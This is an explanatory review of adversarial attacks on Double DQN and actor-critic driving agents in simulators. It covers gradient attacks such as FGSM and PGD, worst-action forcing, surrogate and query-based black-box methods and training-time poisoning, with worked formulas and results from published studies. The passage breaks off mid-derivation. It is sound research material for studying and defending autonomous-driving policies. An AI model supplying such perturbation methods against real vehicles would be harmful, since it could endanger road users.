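# Adversarial attacks on Double DQN and actor-critic driving agents in simulators

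## The agents, the simulators and the attacker

An adversarial attack on a driving agent is a deliberate change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network drive a car badly. The attacker may alter the camera image, the road surface, the surrounding traffic, the control commands or the experience from which the network learns. Researchers study these attacks mostly in driving simulators, where crashes harm no one and the same stretch of road can be driven many times. The agents they attack mostly belong to two families. Double Deep Q-Networks (DDQN) estimate the value of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic agents, such as the early and influential Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), learn a driving policy directly and use a separate value estimate to guide training.

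Double DQN and actor-critic agents both learn by reinforcement. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the last few frames from a camera on a simulated car's bonnet, and chooses an action (steer left, hold straight or steer right). The simulator then moves the car and gives the agent a reward, which is positive for progress along the road and negative for a collision. The total reward over an episode is the return. During training, a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent learns by trial and error, without being given the correct steering angle. Training shifts its policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) towards actions that led to a higher return.

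Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, distinguish the state of the environment from the observation, which is what the sensors deliver and may not match the state. Many attacks change the observation but not the state. For example, the car is still in the middle of its lane, but the network responds to a slightly altered image.

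### DQN and Double DQN

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) takes an observation s and outputs a number Q(s, a) for each action a. This number estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes a now and acts well afterwards. When the agent drives, it takes the action with the highest number.

Training pulls each estimate towards a target computed from what happened next. Suppose the car takes action a in situation s, earns reward r and arrives in situation s′. DQN keeps two sets of weights: the online network θ, which changes throughout training, and the target network θ⁻, an older copy of the online network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. The DQN target is

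y = r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a; θ⁻)

and the loss is the squared difference (y − Q(s, a; θ))². If the episode ends at s′, the target is r alone.

Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because early estimates contain errors, and taking the maximum favours actions whose errors are upward. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.5 for three steering actions and 0.8 for nine. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, so they can change the ranking of actions, which an equal overshoot everywhere would not do. The errors also spread, because each target builds on earlier estimates.

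Double DQN splits the maximum in two. The online network selects the next action and the target network values it:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a; θ); θ⁻)

In this example, the reward is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. The online network estimates the values of left, straight and right in the next situation as 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, and the target network estimates them as 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2. DQN uses the largest target-network value, 1.2, so its target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.58. Double DQN selects the action with the highest online-network value, straight, and uses the target network's value for that action, 0.8, so its target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22.

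The two algorithms are otherwise identical. Like a DQN, a trained DDQN outputs one value per action and picks the action with the highest value. Any attack that uses a DQN's action values can therefore run against a DDQN without modification.

An attack may succeed at different rates against a DDQN and a DQN, because the two train on different targets and so learn different weights. Across 49 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that double Q-learning raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's. In a bachelor's thesis, *Effects of action space discretization and DQN extensions on algorithm robustness*, Sozuduz (2023) added double Q-learning to a DQN in the CARLA driving simulator and saw worse training and weaker performance on new maps, but this evidence is weak because it comes from one random seed and ten test episodes per map. Neither result measures performance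 under attack, so neither gives a reason to assume that a DDQN is harder or easier to fool than a DQN.

### A3C

A3C samples its actions from a probability distribution instead of ranking them by value. Its actor outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action, and its critic outputs a single number V(s), the expected return from the current state. In the version that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the actor and critic share every layer of the network except the last.

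Several workers train at the same time, each in its own copy of the simulator. A worker drives for a few steps (at most five in the Atari and racing experiments), computes gradients and applies them to weights that all the workers share, without waiting for the others. The workers are in different places at any moment, so the network trains on varied experience, which a DQN gets from a memory of past steps.

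After k steps from time t, the worker adds up what it earned and lets the critic fill in the rest:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

The advantage is the difference between this outcome and what the critic had expected, A = Rₜ − V(sₜ). The two losses follow from it:

policy loss = −log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A − β · H(π(sₜ))

value loss = (Rₜ − V(sₜ))²

The policy loss treats A as a fixed number. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly across actions. The entropy term has a small weight β (0.01 in the racing experiments) and keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. Suppose a car earns 0.5 on each of two steps, γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimates are 1.2 for the starting point and 1.0 for the point the car reaches. Then Rₜ = 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76 and A = 0.56. The steps went better than the critic expected, so training makes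 the action at the start more likely and raises the critic's estimate for the starting point.

After training, only the actor controls the car. The critic may still estimate values, but these don't affect the driving, so an attacker at run time has to change the actor's output. During training, however, a corrupted critic produces wrong advantages, and the actor learns from them.

The agents' outputs also differ, which affects what counts as a successful attack. A DQN or DDQN agent changes its action only when another action's value overtakes that of the current best. In the worked example, the online network values straight 0.4 above left, so an attack that narrows the gap by less than 0.4 does not change the steering. If an A3C agent samples its actions, a perturbation that raises the probability of "left" from 5% to 30% makes the car steer left more often, though it will still go straight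 on most steps.

### The simulators

TORCS is an open-source car-racing game. Mnih and colleagues gave their agents the current frame as a colour image, a fixed set of driving actions, and a reward proportional to the car's speed along the centre of the track. A3C did best of the four methods they compared, reaching roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score after about 12 hours of training. But a method that does well in one environment can do badly in another. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, the same paper lists a score of about −82 for A3C and about 1,217 for Double DQN. Every attack result should include the agent's score without the attack, because a low score under attack is not evidence that the attack worked if the agent could not drive without it.

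CARLA simulates city streets with traffic and weather. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained seven kinds of agent in CARLA on front-camera images of 84 × 84 pixels with three colour channels. Each agent controlled steering, throttle and brake, either by choosing among nine discrete actions or by producing two continuous numbers. The reward increased with progress and speed, and fell by 100 for a collision and by 0.5 for steering off the road.

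Other studies set up CARLA differently. The agents in *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) receive speed and planned waypoints as well as the camera image, and they set steering and throttle continuously. Sozuduz used a bird's-eye picture of the road that software draws from the simulator's data. An attack on camera pixels has no direct counterpart for an agent that reads such a picture, so knowing that a study used CARLA is not enough to tell what was attacked.

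Three lighter environments are common because they run fast. In CarRacing, the agent sees a small track from above as a colour image, controls steering, accelerator and brake, and earns a reward for each new piece of track it covers, less a small penalty per frame. Sozuduz used it for preliminary tests and moved to CARLA because CarRacing gives no insight into realistic traffic. The Donkey Car simulator, which accompanies a hobbyist's model car, supplies a forward camera image, takes steering and throttle commands, and typically rewards speed near the centre line. In highway-env, a simplified multi-lane road, the agent usually receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of an image. It can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and the reward favours speed and penalises collisions. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement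 Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests its attack in highway-env.

Of these simulators, the traffic simulator SUMO provides observations least like camera images. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The agent observes 26 numbers: the car's speed and heading, and four measurements for each of the six nearest vehicles. It outputs a single acceleration value and never steers, so an attack in this environment can directly change only the car's speed.

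Researchers usually limit a perturbation by a bound ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The effect of a given ε depends on the type of input. On an 8-bit camera image scaled to the range 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of under eight brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, but the attacker may apply it to all 21,168 values of an 84 × 84 colour image at once. A list of sensor readings has only a couple of dozen values to change, but each one represents a physical quantity. If the designer scales distances up to 200 metres to the same range, an ε of 0.03 lets the attacker change the reported distance to a neighbouring car by up to six metres.

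All these environments allow closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the agent sees next. After one wrong steering action, the agent may see in the next frame that the car has drifted and correct it. The error may also put the car in a position the agent never encountered in training, where its next action is worse. Counting changed actions on recorded frames cannot distinguish these two cases.

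### What the attacker can reach, know and want

Demontis and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker can change and what the attacker can only monitor. For driving, the possible points of access run from the sensor to the training data:

- **The observation.** The attacker changes pixels or sensor readings on their way to the network. The change need not be noise: Xiong and Chang replace the current reading of one sensor with a genuine reading from ten steps earlier, an attack to which no ε applies.
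- **The scene.** A printed pattern or an altered road surface reaches the agent through an honest camera and honest physics.
- **The traffic.** The attacker drives another car. Sharif and Marijan trained such cars to provoke errors in the victim, the agent under attack.
- **The commands.** The network chooses correctly and the attacker alters the steering or throttle value afterwards.
- **The training.** The attacker tampers with observations, actions or rewards while the agent is still learning, for example to plant a backdoor that a particular trigger later sets off.

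Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and relies on querying the victim, watching it, or using a surrogate, a network trained to stand in for it. Wei and colleagues combine a learned attacker with white-box access. One network selects when to attack and which acceleration the victim should choose, and the attack then computes the perturbation from the victim's gradients.

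The term "black-box" covers a wide range of attackers. Xiong and Chang's attacker has no access to the victim's weights, but it sees the observation and the victim's intended action at every step, and it can swap sensor data inside the car. Sharif and Marijan's hostile cars have no access to the victim's inputs, outputs or weights, and are far easier to imagine on a public road. How often the attacker can intervene also matters. Wei and colleagues allow 5 interventions in an episode of at most 30 steps, while Xiong and Chang allow 30 in an episode of at most 50.

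The attacker's goal may be to lower the victim's return, to force a chosen action, or to bring about a chosen end state such as a collision or a stop in the wrong lane. Demontis and colleagues add copying the model without consent and, for attacks on training, making the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. Forcing an action is often a means to an end state, as in the acceleration attack of Wei and colleagues. Lowering the return and causing a crash are different goals, though easy to confuse. In the left-turn task, the agent's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides. A car that drives at full speed for 15 steps and crashes on the last collects 14 before discounting, while one that stands still for the whole episode collects nothing. An attacker who only minimises return should therefore prefer the stationary car to the crash.

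Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, make this argument against attackers that only oppose the victim's reward, and they reward their own attacker for collisions alone. Their results still include both kinds of failure. With ε at 0.03, one of their agents completed the left turn in 3.4% of episodes, collided in 45.3%, and neither crashed nor got across in the remaining half or so. Its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second. The drop in success rate alone would not distinguish the collisions from the episodes in which the agent failed to cross without crashing.

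### Which agents recent studies attack

That agent used TD3, a typical choice in the newer work. Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both use three standard algorithms for their unprotected victims. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a reward for keeping the policy random and trains two critics. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) also has two critics, but its actor outputs one definite action. Xiong and Chang attack PPO, SAC, a driving agent called DARRL that was trained to withstand perturbed observations, and a policy that uses a vision-language model. None of the victims in these three papers is a DDQN or A3C agent. The papers share an author, Xiaolin Chang of Beijing Jiaotong University, so they are better evidence of one group's habits than of the field's.

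Continuous control is a likely reason for the shift. A steering wheel turns through a range of angles, but a DQN or DDQN can only choose from a fixed set of actions. A3C does not have that limit, since its actor can output the mean and variance of a continuous action, but PPO has largely replaced it as the default method. In 2021, Sharif and Marijan still included A3C and plain DQN among the seven algorithms they tested in CARLA. The A3C cars were among the better drivers, both alone and alongside other learning cars.

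The older agents remain useful as test cases. Much of the early work on attacking reinforcement learning used DQN and A3C, so the basic methods were developed on them. The effect of an attack is also easy to see when an agent has only a few actions, because the top action either changes or does not, and the gap between the two highest values shows how close the agent was to choosing differently. Newer algorithms also reuse parts of the older ones. PPO, as Wei and colleagues use it, trains an actor on advantages from a critic, as A3C does. SAC computes its targets from the lower of its two critics' estimates to reduce the same overestimation that Double DQN was designed to address.

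Agents that share components can still differ in their weaknesses. Fan and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on PPO and SAC agents that had both completed every left turn without an attack. At an ε of 0.01, the PPO agents' success rate fell to 41.3%, with a wide spread between training runs, while the SAC agents still succeeded 99.2% of the time. At 0.05, both succeeded less than 10% of the time. Because two actor-critic methods differed this much under a small perturbation on one task in one simulator, neither result can replace a test of A3C, let alone DDQN.

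## Changing the camera image when the network is known

Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss. With the weights fixed, the same calculation gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the loss. An attacker who has the victim's weights can therefore work out which pixels to brighten or darken to make the car choose a different action. Demontis and colleagues regard this white-box setting as often unrealistic, and note that most driving models are not open-source, but they consider it useful to designers as a worst case.

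### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from work on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used it to attack trained reinforcement-learning agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*.

Suppose first that a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, g(s) = Σ wᵢsᵢ. The attacker adds ηᵢ to each input i, where ηᵢ must be between −ε and ε. This changes the output by Σ wᵢηᵢ. Each term is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the perturbation η = ε · sign(w) raises the output the most, by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. This sum has one term per input, and an image has thousands of inputs, so individually negligible changes can add up to a large effect.

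A deep network is not linear, but close to a given observation its loss J changes roughly as a linear function would, with the gradient ∇ₛJ in place of the weights w. This gives the FGSM formula:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ(s))

The attacker needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per observation. The linear approximation is often good enough because, as Huang and colleagues point out, deep networks tend to learn functions made of linear pieces, and these pieces can be surprisingly large.

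Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

sₖ₊₁ = clip(sₖ + α · sign(∇ₛJ(sₖ)), s − ε, s + ε)

Here α is the step size, and the clip keeps each input value within ε of its original value. Some versions, including the one in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), start from a randomly perturbed copy of the observation.

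PGD is usually the stronger attack, but the settings matter. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran PGD with ten steps of size ε/10 in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark for attacks and defences. Averaged over values of ε up to 0.05, a plain DQN on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, kept 85% of its clean score under PGD and 79% under FGSM. PGD's step size probably explains part of this. Without a random start, ten steps of ε/10 move an input by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, whereas FGSM moves every input with a non-zero gradient by the full ε. Larger steps would remove this limitation, and clipping would still keep the change within ε.

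### The loss for each kind of agent

For an image classifier, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. A driving agent's observations come without labels, so Huang and colleagues assume that the agent drives well and treat its own top action, a*, as the correct answer. The attack then raises the cross-entropy between the agent's output and that answer:

J(s) = −log p(a* | s)

For A3C, p is the actor's output, so the loss is −log π(a* | s). The attacker needs neither the critic nor the reward.

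DQN and DDQN agents output values instead of probabilities. Their choice of action offers no useful gradient, because a slight change to a pixel almost never changes which value is highest. Huang and colleagues therefore pass the DQN's values through a softmax:

p(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The softmax turns values of 1.0 for left, 1.4 for straight and 0.9 for right into probabilities of 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest value. The same loss works for a DDQN, with Q taken from the online network because that network chooses the driving actions. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same form of FGSM, with a cross-entropy loss on the softmax of the network's output.

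The gradient of this loss shows what the attack does when there are several actions:

∇ₛJ = Σ_b p(b | s) · ∇ₛ[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a*)]

Each rival action b contributes its own direction to the gradient, weighted by its probability. If there is only one rival, FGSM finds the best perturbation under the linear approximation. With eight rivals, as in the nine-action CARLA agents, these contributions can partly cancel.

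The softmax also makes the attack sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the values of two actions may differ so much that the computer rounds the top probability to 1 and loses part of the gradient. The attack may then fail for numerical reasons, and a tester could mistake the failure for robustness. Attacking the difference between two action values, without the softmax, avoids this problem.

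### When the chosen action flips

The same linear approximation gives the smallest ε that changes an action. Let g(s) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, b) be the gap between the top action and a rival. By the reasoning behind FGSM, the attacker can shrink the gap by at most ε · Σ|∂g/∂sᵢ|, so the rival overtakes once

ε > g(s) / Σᵢ |∂g/∂sᵢ|

An agent that receives four stacked grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 input values. If the gap is 0.5 and the gradient of the gap has an average size of 0.001 per input, the gradient sizes add up to 28.2 and the action flips at an ε of about 0.018. On an 8-bit image, that is 4.5 grey levels out of 255.

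Another action can be easier to force than the second-best one. If the second-best action had a gap of 0.4 and a summed gradient of 10, forcing it would take an ε of 0.04. The rival in the example would need a smaller ε, despite its wider gap. For A3C, the condition holds with g(s) = log π(a* | s) − log π(b | s). Crossing the threshold makes b the most probable action, but an agent that samples its actions may still take another.

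Random noise of the same size changes the gap far less. If every gradient in the example is exactly 0.001 in size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.018 at random, most of the effects cancel. The gap then typically changes by about 0.003, 168 times less than the attacker achieves with the same ε. Researchers have reported a Q-learning driver that withstood sensor noise, but this is poor evidence that it would withstand perturbations computed from the network's gradients.

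The condition is only an estimate. It assumes that the network stays linear over the whole distance ε and that every pixel can get brighter or darker, although a black pixel cannot get darker. It also assumes that the attacker can alter all four frames at each step. An attacker who can change the stack in the car's software just before it reaches the network could do that, and could give the same frame a different perturbation each time it appears in the stack. An attacker who tampers with the camera's output can change each frame only once, before the later frames exist. If the three older frames were clean and the attacker could change only the newest, the sum in the example would fall to 7.1 and the required ε would rise to 0.071, or 18 grey levels.

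### DQN, TRPO and A3C in Atari games

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on agents that play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update moves the policy. All the agents received the same 84 × 84 × 4 input as in the worked example. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different starting weights, kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

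An ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. This ε changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of one grey level, so the altered image becomes identical to the original when stored in 8 bits. The attacker therefore needs access to the unrounded numbers that enter the network, or a larger ε if they can only edit the camera's 8-bit files. The result also suggests that these agents were far more fragile than the one in the worked example, where an ε of 0.001 flips the action only if the gap is below 0.028.

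The researchers also tried concentrating the same total change on fewer pixels. With ε at 0.001, the total is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In Pong, this attack added a false ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball. Concentrated changes are easier to see, but for a given ε they did the most damage overall. The linear approximation predicts this greater damage, because the attacker puts the whole change into the pixels with the steepest gradients.

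All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN most of all, especially to evenly spread perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the network's architecture is unlikely to be the cause, since they used the same one for all three.

The way Q-values work may be part of the answer. Q(s, a) measures the expected return if the agent acts well after the first action, so a mistake that the agent can correct a moment later hardly lowers the value. On an empty straight road, the Q-values for steering left and going straight can therefore be nearly equal. But an attacker who intervenes at every frame also prevents the correction, and the car keeps turning left. Actor-critic training repeatedly raises the probability of the better action, even when its advantage is small, which can push the actor's outputs further apart. Sampling may also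 help A3C and TRPO, because a small shift in probability changes only some of their actions.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations from differences in training. The A3C and TRPO agents each trained for 200 million steps, while the researchers trained DQN for two days on a different type of machine. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, left only one agent good enough to test. The softmax rounding problem can also make a very confident actor look more robust than it is. Measuring the ratio in the flip condition on clean frames would show whether the A3C agents had wider gaps relative to their gradients. The study included no DDQN and no driving task.

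### Aiming for the worst action

The attack of Huang and colleagues makes the agent less likely to take its best action, but the action it takes instead may be almost as good. Suppose a car approaches a queue of traffic, and its network assigns a value of 1.0 to braking, 0.9 to coasting and −4.0 to accelerating. An attack that only lowers the probability of braking will probably make the car coast.

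Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, try to force the action with the lowest Q-value instead. They call this action a_w and minimise

J(s) = −log p(a_w | s)

where p is again a softmax of the Q-values. They prove that the perturbation with the lowest J gives the worst action its highest possible probability. The proof is short, since J is just the negative logarithm of that probability, and it does not guarantee that a gradient step will find the minimum.

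Their attack on a DDQN has a second part, which checks each perturbation before using it:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of J from the target network's values and scales it to unit length.
2. The attacker moves the observation against this gradient by several randomly chosen distances, which gives a set of candidates.
3. For each candidate, the online network picks an action.
4. The target network values that action in the true, unaltered situation.
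5. The attacker uses the candidate whose action has the lowest value.

The most harmful action is often the hardest to force. In the braking example, if the summed gradient is 28.2 for both coasting and accelerating, coasting outranks braking at an ε of 0.0035, or less than one grey level, while accelerating needs 0.18, or about 45 grey levels. The check in the last three steps lets the attacker choose the most harmful action that it can still force.

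Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on DDQN agents in two classic control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In mountain car, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth until the car can climb a hill. Despite the name, mountain car has no road, traffic or camera image. In both tasks, the gradient attack with the check lowered the return the most, followed by random noise with the same check. Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack lowered it less, as did a version that followed the gradient for many steps without the check.

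Random noise worked better when each perturbation was checked for its effect than gradient descent did without that check, so much of the improvement seems to come from the check rather than from the worst-action objective. This makes the comparison with FGSM uneven, because FGSM generates a single perturbation and uses it whether or not it works. The two tasks also have only a handful of inputs, so their results are weak evidence of how the attacks would rank on images.

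The researchers designed a similar attack for DDPG, an actor-critic method whose actor outputs one definite continuous action. DDPG's critic estimates Q(s, a), and the attacker changes the observation to lower that estimate:

∇ₛQ = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂U) · (∂U/∂s)

where U(s) is the actor's action. Only the last term changes what the actor does. The term ∂Q/∂s lowers the critic's estimate by changing the situation that the critic evaluates, which has no effect on the car, so part of the perturbation may be wasted. The paper compares attack strengths only for DDQN and a simpler form of Q-learning. DDPG appears in its experiments on adversarial training, a defence that exposes agents to attacks while they learn.

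Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, warn that an attack that relies on the agent's critic fails if the critic has learned poorly or its gradients are uninformative. They propose two alternatives for DDPG and PPO. One trains a new critic specifically for the attack, and the other uses no value estimates and moves the agent's action as far as possible from its original choice.

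A3C's critic estimates only V(s), so it cannot rank the available actions. To find the worst action, an attacker would have to train a separate Q-network or assume that it is the actor's least probable action. That assumption can be wrong, because an actor may give two inferior actions equally low probabilities even though only one of them causes a crash.

### FGSM on a simulated highway

Pan, Xiao and colleagues carried out white-box attacks in TORCS, and a survey by Demontis and colleagues lists two other studies that used FGSM-type attacks to make a driving agent leave its lane. Demontis and colleagues found it unclear whether an attacker could compute such perturbations fast enough to affect a moving car. For each observation, FGSM needs one gradient calculation and ten-step PGD needs ten, and these must finish before the next observation arrives.

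Two studies from the same research group attack plain DQN agents in highway-env, with sharply different results. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM for 100 episodes in each of two scenarios. On the open highway, the average reward fell from 30.63 to 5.87 and the collision rate rose from 3% to 50%. In a merging scenario, the reward fell from 11.93 to 2.90 and the collision rate rose from 1% to 69%. By contrast, in the RoAd-RL benchmark, the DQN agent on the highway kept 97% of its clean score under FGSM and 99% under PGD.

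These percentages are averages over five values of ε from 0 to 0.05, which could hide a larger drop at the top of the range. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, however, because even if the entire loss under FGSM had occurred at 0.05, the score there would have been only about 12% below the clean one, compared with 81% in the earlier study. The simplest explanation is that Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, who do not report their ε, used a much larger value. The agents also differed, and the DQN in RoAd-RL reached a reward of only 19.1 in training.

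Both agents received 25 numbers rather than a camera image, so the sum in the flip condition had 25 terms instead of 28,224. With the gradient and gap of the worked example, the action would flip only at an ε of 20, which is impossible for inputs between 0 and 1. A network with so few inputs needs much steeper gradients for a small ε to change its action. But it can still be vulnerable, since the LunarLander DQN has only eight inputs and lost a fifth of its score.

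The PPO driver's apparent robustness in the benchmark may be misleading. It scored exactly 1.000 times its clean result under every attack and every defence, including defences that severely distorted the SAC driver's observations. The PPO agent had probably learned to behave in much the same way whatever it observed. Attacks on the observation cannot harm such an agent, but it doesn't respond to traffic either.

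### Whether double Q-learning changes robustness

Double Q-learning changes the training target, which can change both the gap and the gradients in the flip condition. If it lowered every action's value by the same constant, neither would change. If it halved every value, both would halve and the required ε would stay the same. Robustness changes only when the correction is uneven across actions or situations, and the algorithm does not determine whether this helps the attacker or the agent.

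Sozuduz compared DQN and DDQN in CARLA and used "robustness" to mean coping with unfamiliar maps, not with attacks. The agents trained in Town03, a large urban map with a roundabout, and then drove on that map and two others, a small mountain town with a figure-of-eight highway and a town built on a grid. A new map puts the agent in new situations, but its input is still accurate, whereas a white-box attack alters the input in a direction computed from the network's weights. An agent that drives well on every map may still have narrow gaps between its action values, and one that has memorised its training town may have wide gaps on the roads it knows even if it fails everywhere else.

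The results on new maps may also understate how well the DDQN can perform. Sozuduz chose the thesis's single random seed by running the plain DQN with several and keeping one that gave typical results, but that seed may have been unlucky for the DDQN. A 24-hour limit on the university's supercomputer ended training at 500,000 steps, when some agents were still improving, and there was no time to tune the settings for each algorithm. The DDQN produced lower Q-values than the DQN, as intended, but Sozuduz suggests that they may have become too low and led the agent to a poorer policy.

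Studies of attacks on DDQN agents do not settle whether they are more robust than plain DQN agents. Pattanaik and colleagues compared their DDQN with a simpler Q-learning method instead of a plain DQN. Although Zhang and colleagues call their agents DQN, the agents use double Q-learning and prioritised replay, which samples surprising experiences more often during training.

A proper comparison would train DQN and DDQN agents with the same network, camera images, actions, rewards and amount of experience, and change only the learning target. It would tune each algorithm separately and report how well each agent drives without an attack. The attacks should include FGSM and PGD at several values of ε, with random noise of the same size as a control. They should act directly on the gap between action values, so that differences in the scale of the Q-values do not distort the result. The tests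 should be closed-loop, count collisions separately from return, and cover more than one set of actions. Sozuduz found that Q-values grew steeply as the number of steering and acceleration choices increased, and double Q-learning may matter more where overestimation is greater.

RoAd-RL offers a partial template, with five values of ε, three random seeds and 40 episodes for each combination, but its seeds vary only the test episodes, not the agents' training. Two DQNs trained from different starting weights can differ in robustness as much as a DQN and a DDQN, so a comparison needs several independently trained agents of each kind rather than more episodes with the same two agents.

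## Attacking without access to the network

An attacker without the victim's weights cannot compute the gradient that FGSM needs. The attacker can train a surrogate model and use its gradient, or query the victim with slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the changes in its output. Both methods require computation on every frame, so an attacker may prefer to compute one perturbation from a few early frames and add it to all the later ones. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao et al., 2022) tests all of these methods on a plain DQN that drives in TORCS.

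### Borrowing a surrogate's gradient

In the simplest version, the attacker never queries the victim. They train a surrogate driving agent in the victim's simulator with the victim's reward. During the attack, they run FGSM on the surrogate to compute a perturbation for each frame meant for the victim, then add it to that frame.

An attack can work even if the surrogate's gradient only roughly matches the victim's. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, which determine whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, so the attack depends on how often the two networks' signs match. Suppose they match on pixels that carry 60% of the victim's summed gradient magnitude. The other 40% cancels an equal share of the effect, leaving the attack with 20% of its white-box strength. An agent that changed its action at an ε of 0.018 in the earlier worked example would then change it at about 0.09. The weakened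 attack still moves the gap between actions about 34 times as far as random noise of the same size.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, measured how often perturbations made for one DQN also affect another. The victim DQN was learning a three-action version of Pong from stacks of four 80 × 80 greyscale frames. They computed perturbations for 100 observations from the victim's experience memory, then tried them on a second Q-network with a similar architecture. More than 70% also affected the second network. But both networks had trained on the same experience, which an outside attacker would rarely have, and the test used stored frames instead of a running game.

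In TORCS, Pan and colleagues used another DQN as the surrogate. With ε at 0.05, the victim's return over the first 500 frames fell from 571.4 to 45.2, compared with 5.8 under white-box FGSM. This surrogate also had the advantage of learning in the same simulator and with the same algorithm as the victim. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, tested surrogates with the victim's architecture and with a different one. However, the two TORCS designs had identical convolutional layers and differed only by one extra layer near the output.

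The 2019 version also trains surrogates by imitation. The attacker feeds observations sᵢ to the victim, records its Q-values qᵢ, and trains the surrogate to minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · ln [pᵢ(a) / p̂(a | sᵢ; θ)], with pᵢ = softmax(qᵢ / τ)

where p̂ is the softmax of the surrogate's own outputs. The temperature τ controls how much attention the surrogate pays to the victim's top action. In the earlier softmax example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of going straight from 0.44 to 0.98. In TORCS, imitation surrogates did more damage than surrogates that had learned to drive independently. The method needs queries, but the attacker can make them all before the attack begins. It should work unchanged on a DDQN, and on A3C with the actor's probabilities in place of pᵢ, though neither version of the paper tests those agents.

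Behzadan and Munir also used a surrogate in their policy induction attack, which targets a DQN that is still learning. The attacker first trains a separate DQN to lose at Pong, then trains a replica of the victim on the same observations, actions and rewards that the victim receives. Before the victim sees each new state s′, the attacker perturbs it so that the replica's target network gives the highest value to the action the losing DQN would choose. The victim then uses the altered s′ to compute its learning target. In the experiment, the victim soon earned less reward than an unattacked agent and kept losing until the end.

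The attacker kept perturbing the frames while the researchers measured the reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from a badly learned policy and how much from misreading the current frame. A DDQN would also change the attack, because its online network selects the action in the learning target. The attacker would have to fool a copy of the online network as well as the target network, which the study did not try.

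### Estimating the gradient from the victim's outputs

An attacker who can submit any image and read the victim's Q-values does not need a surrogate. Pan and colleagues' attacker uses the same worst-action loss L as Pattanaik and colleagues, which falls as the action with the lowest Q-value becomes more likely. To find out how pixel i affects L, the attacker raises the pixel by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

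∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

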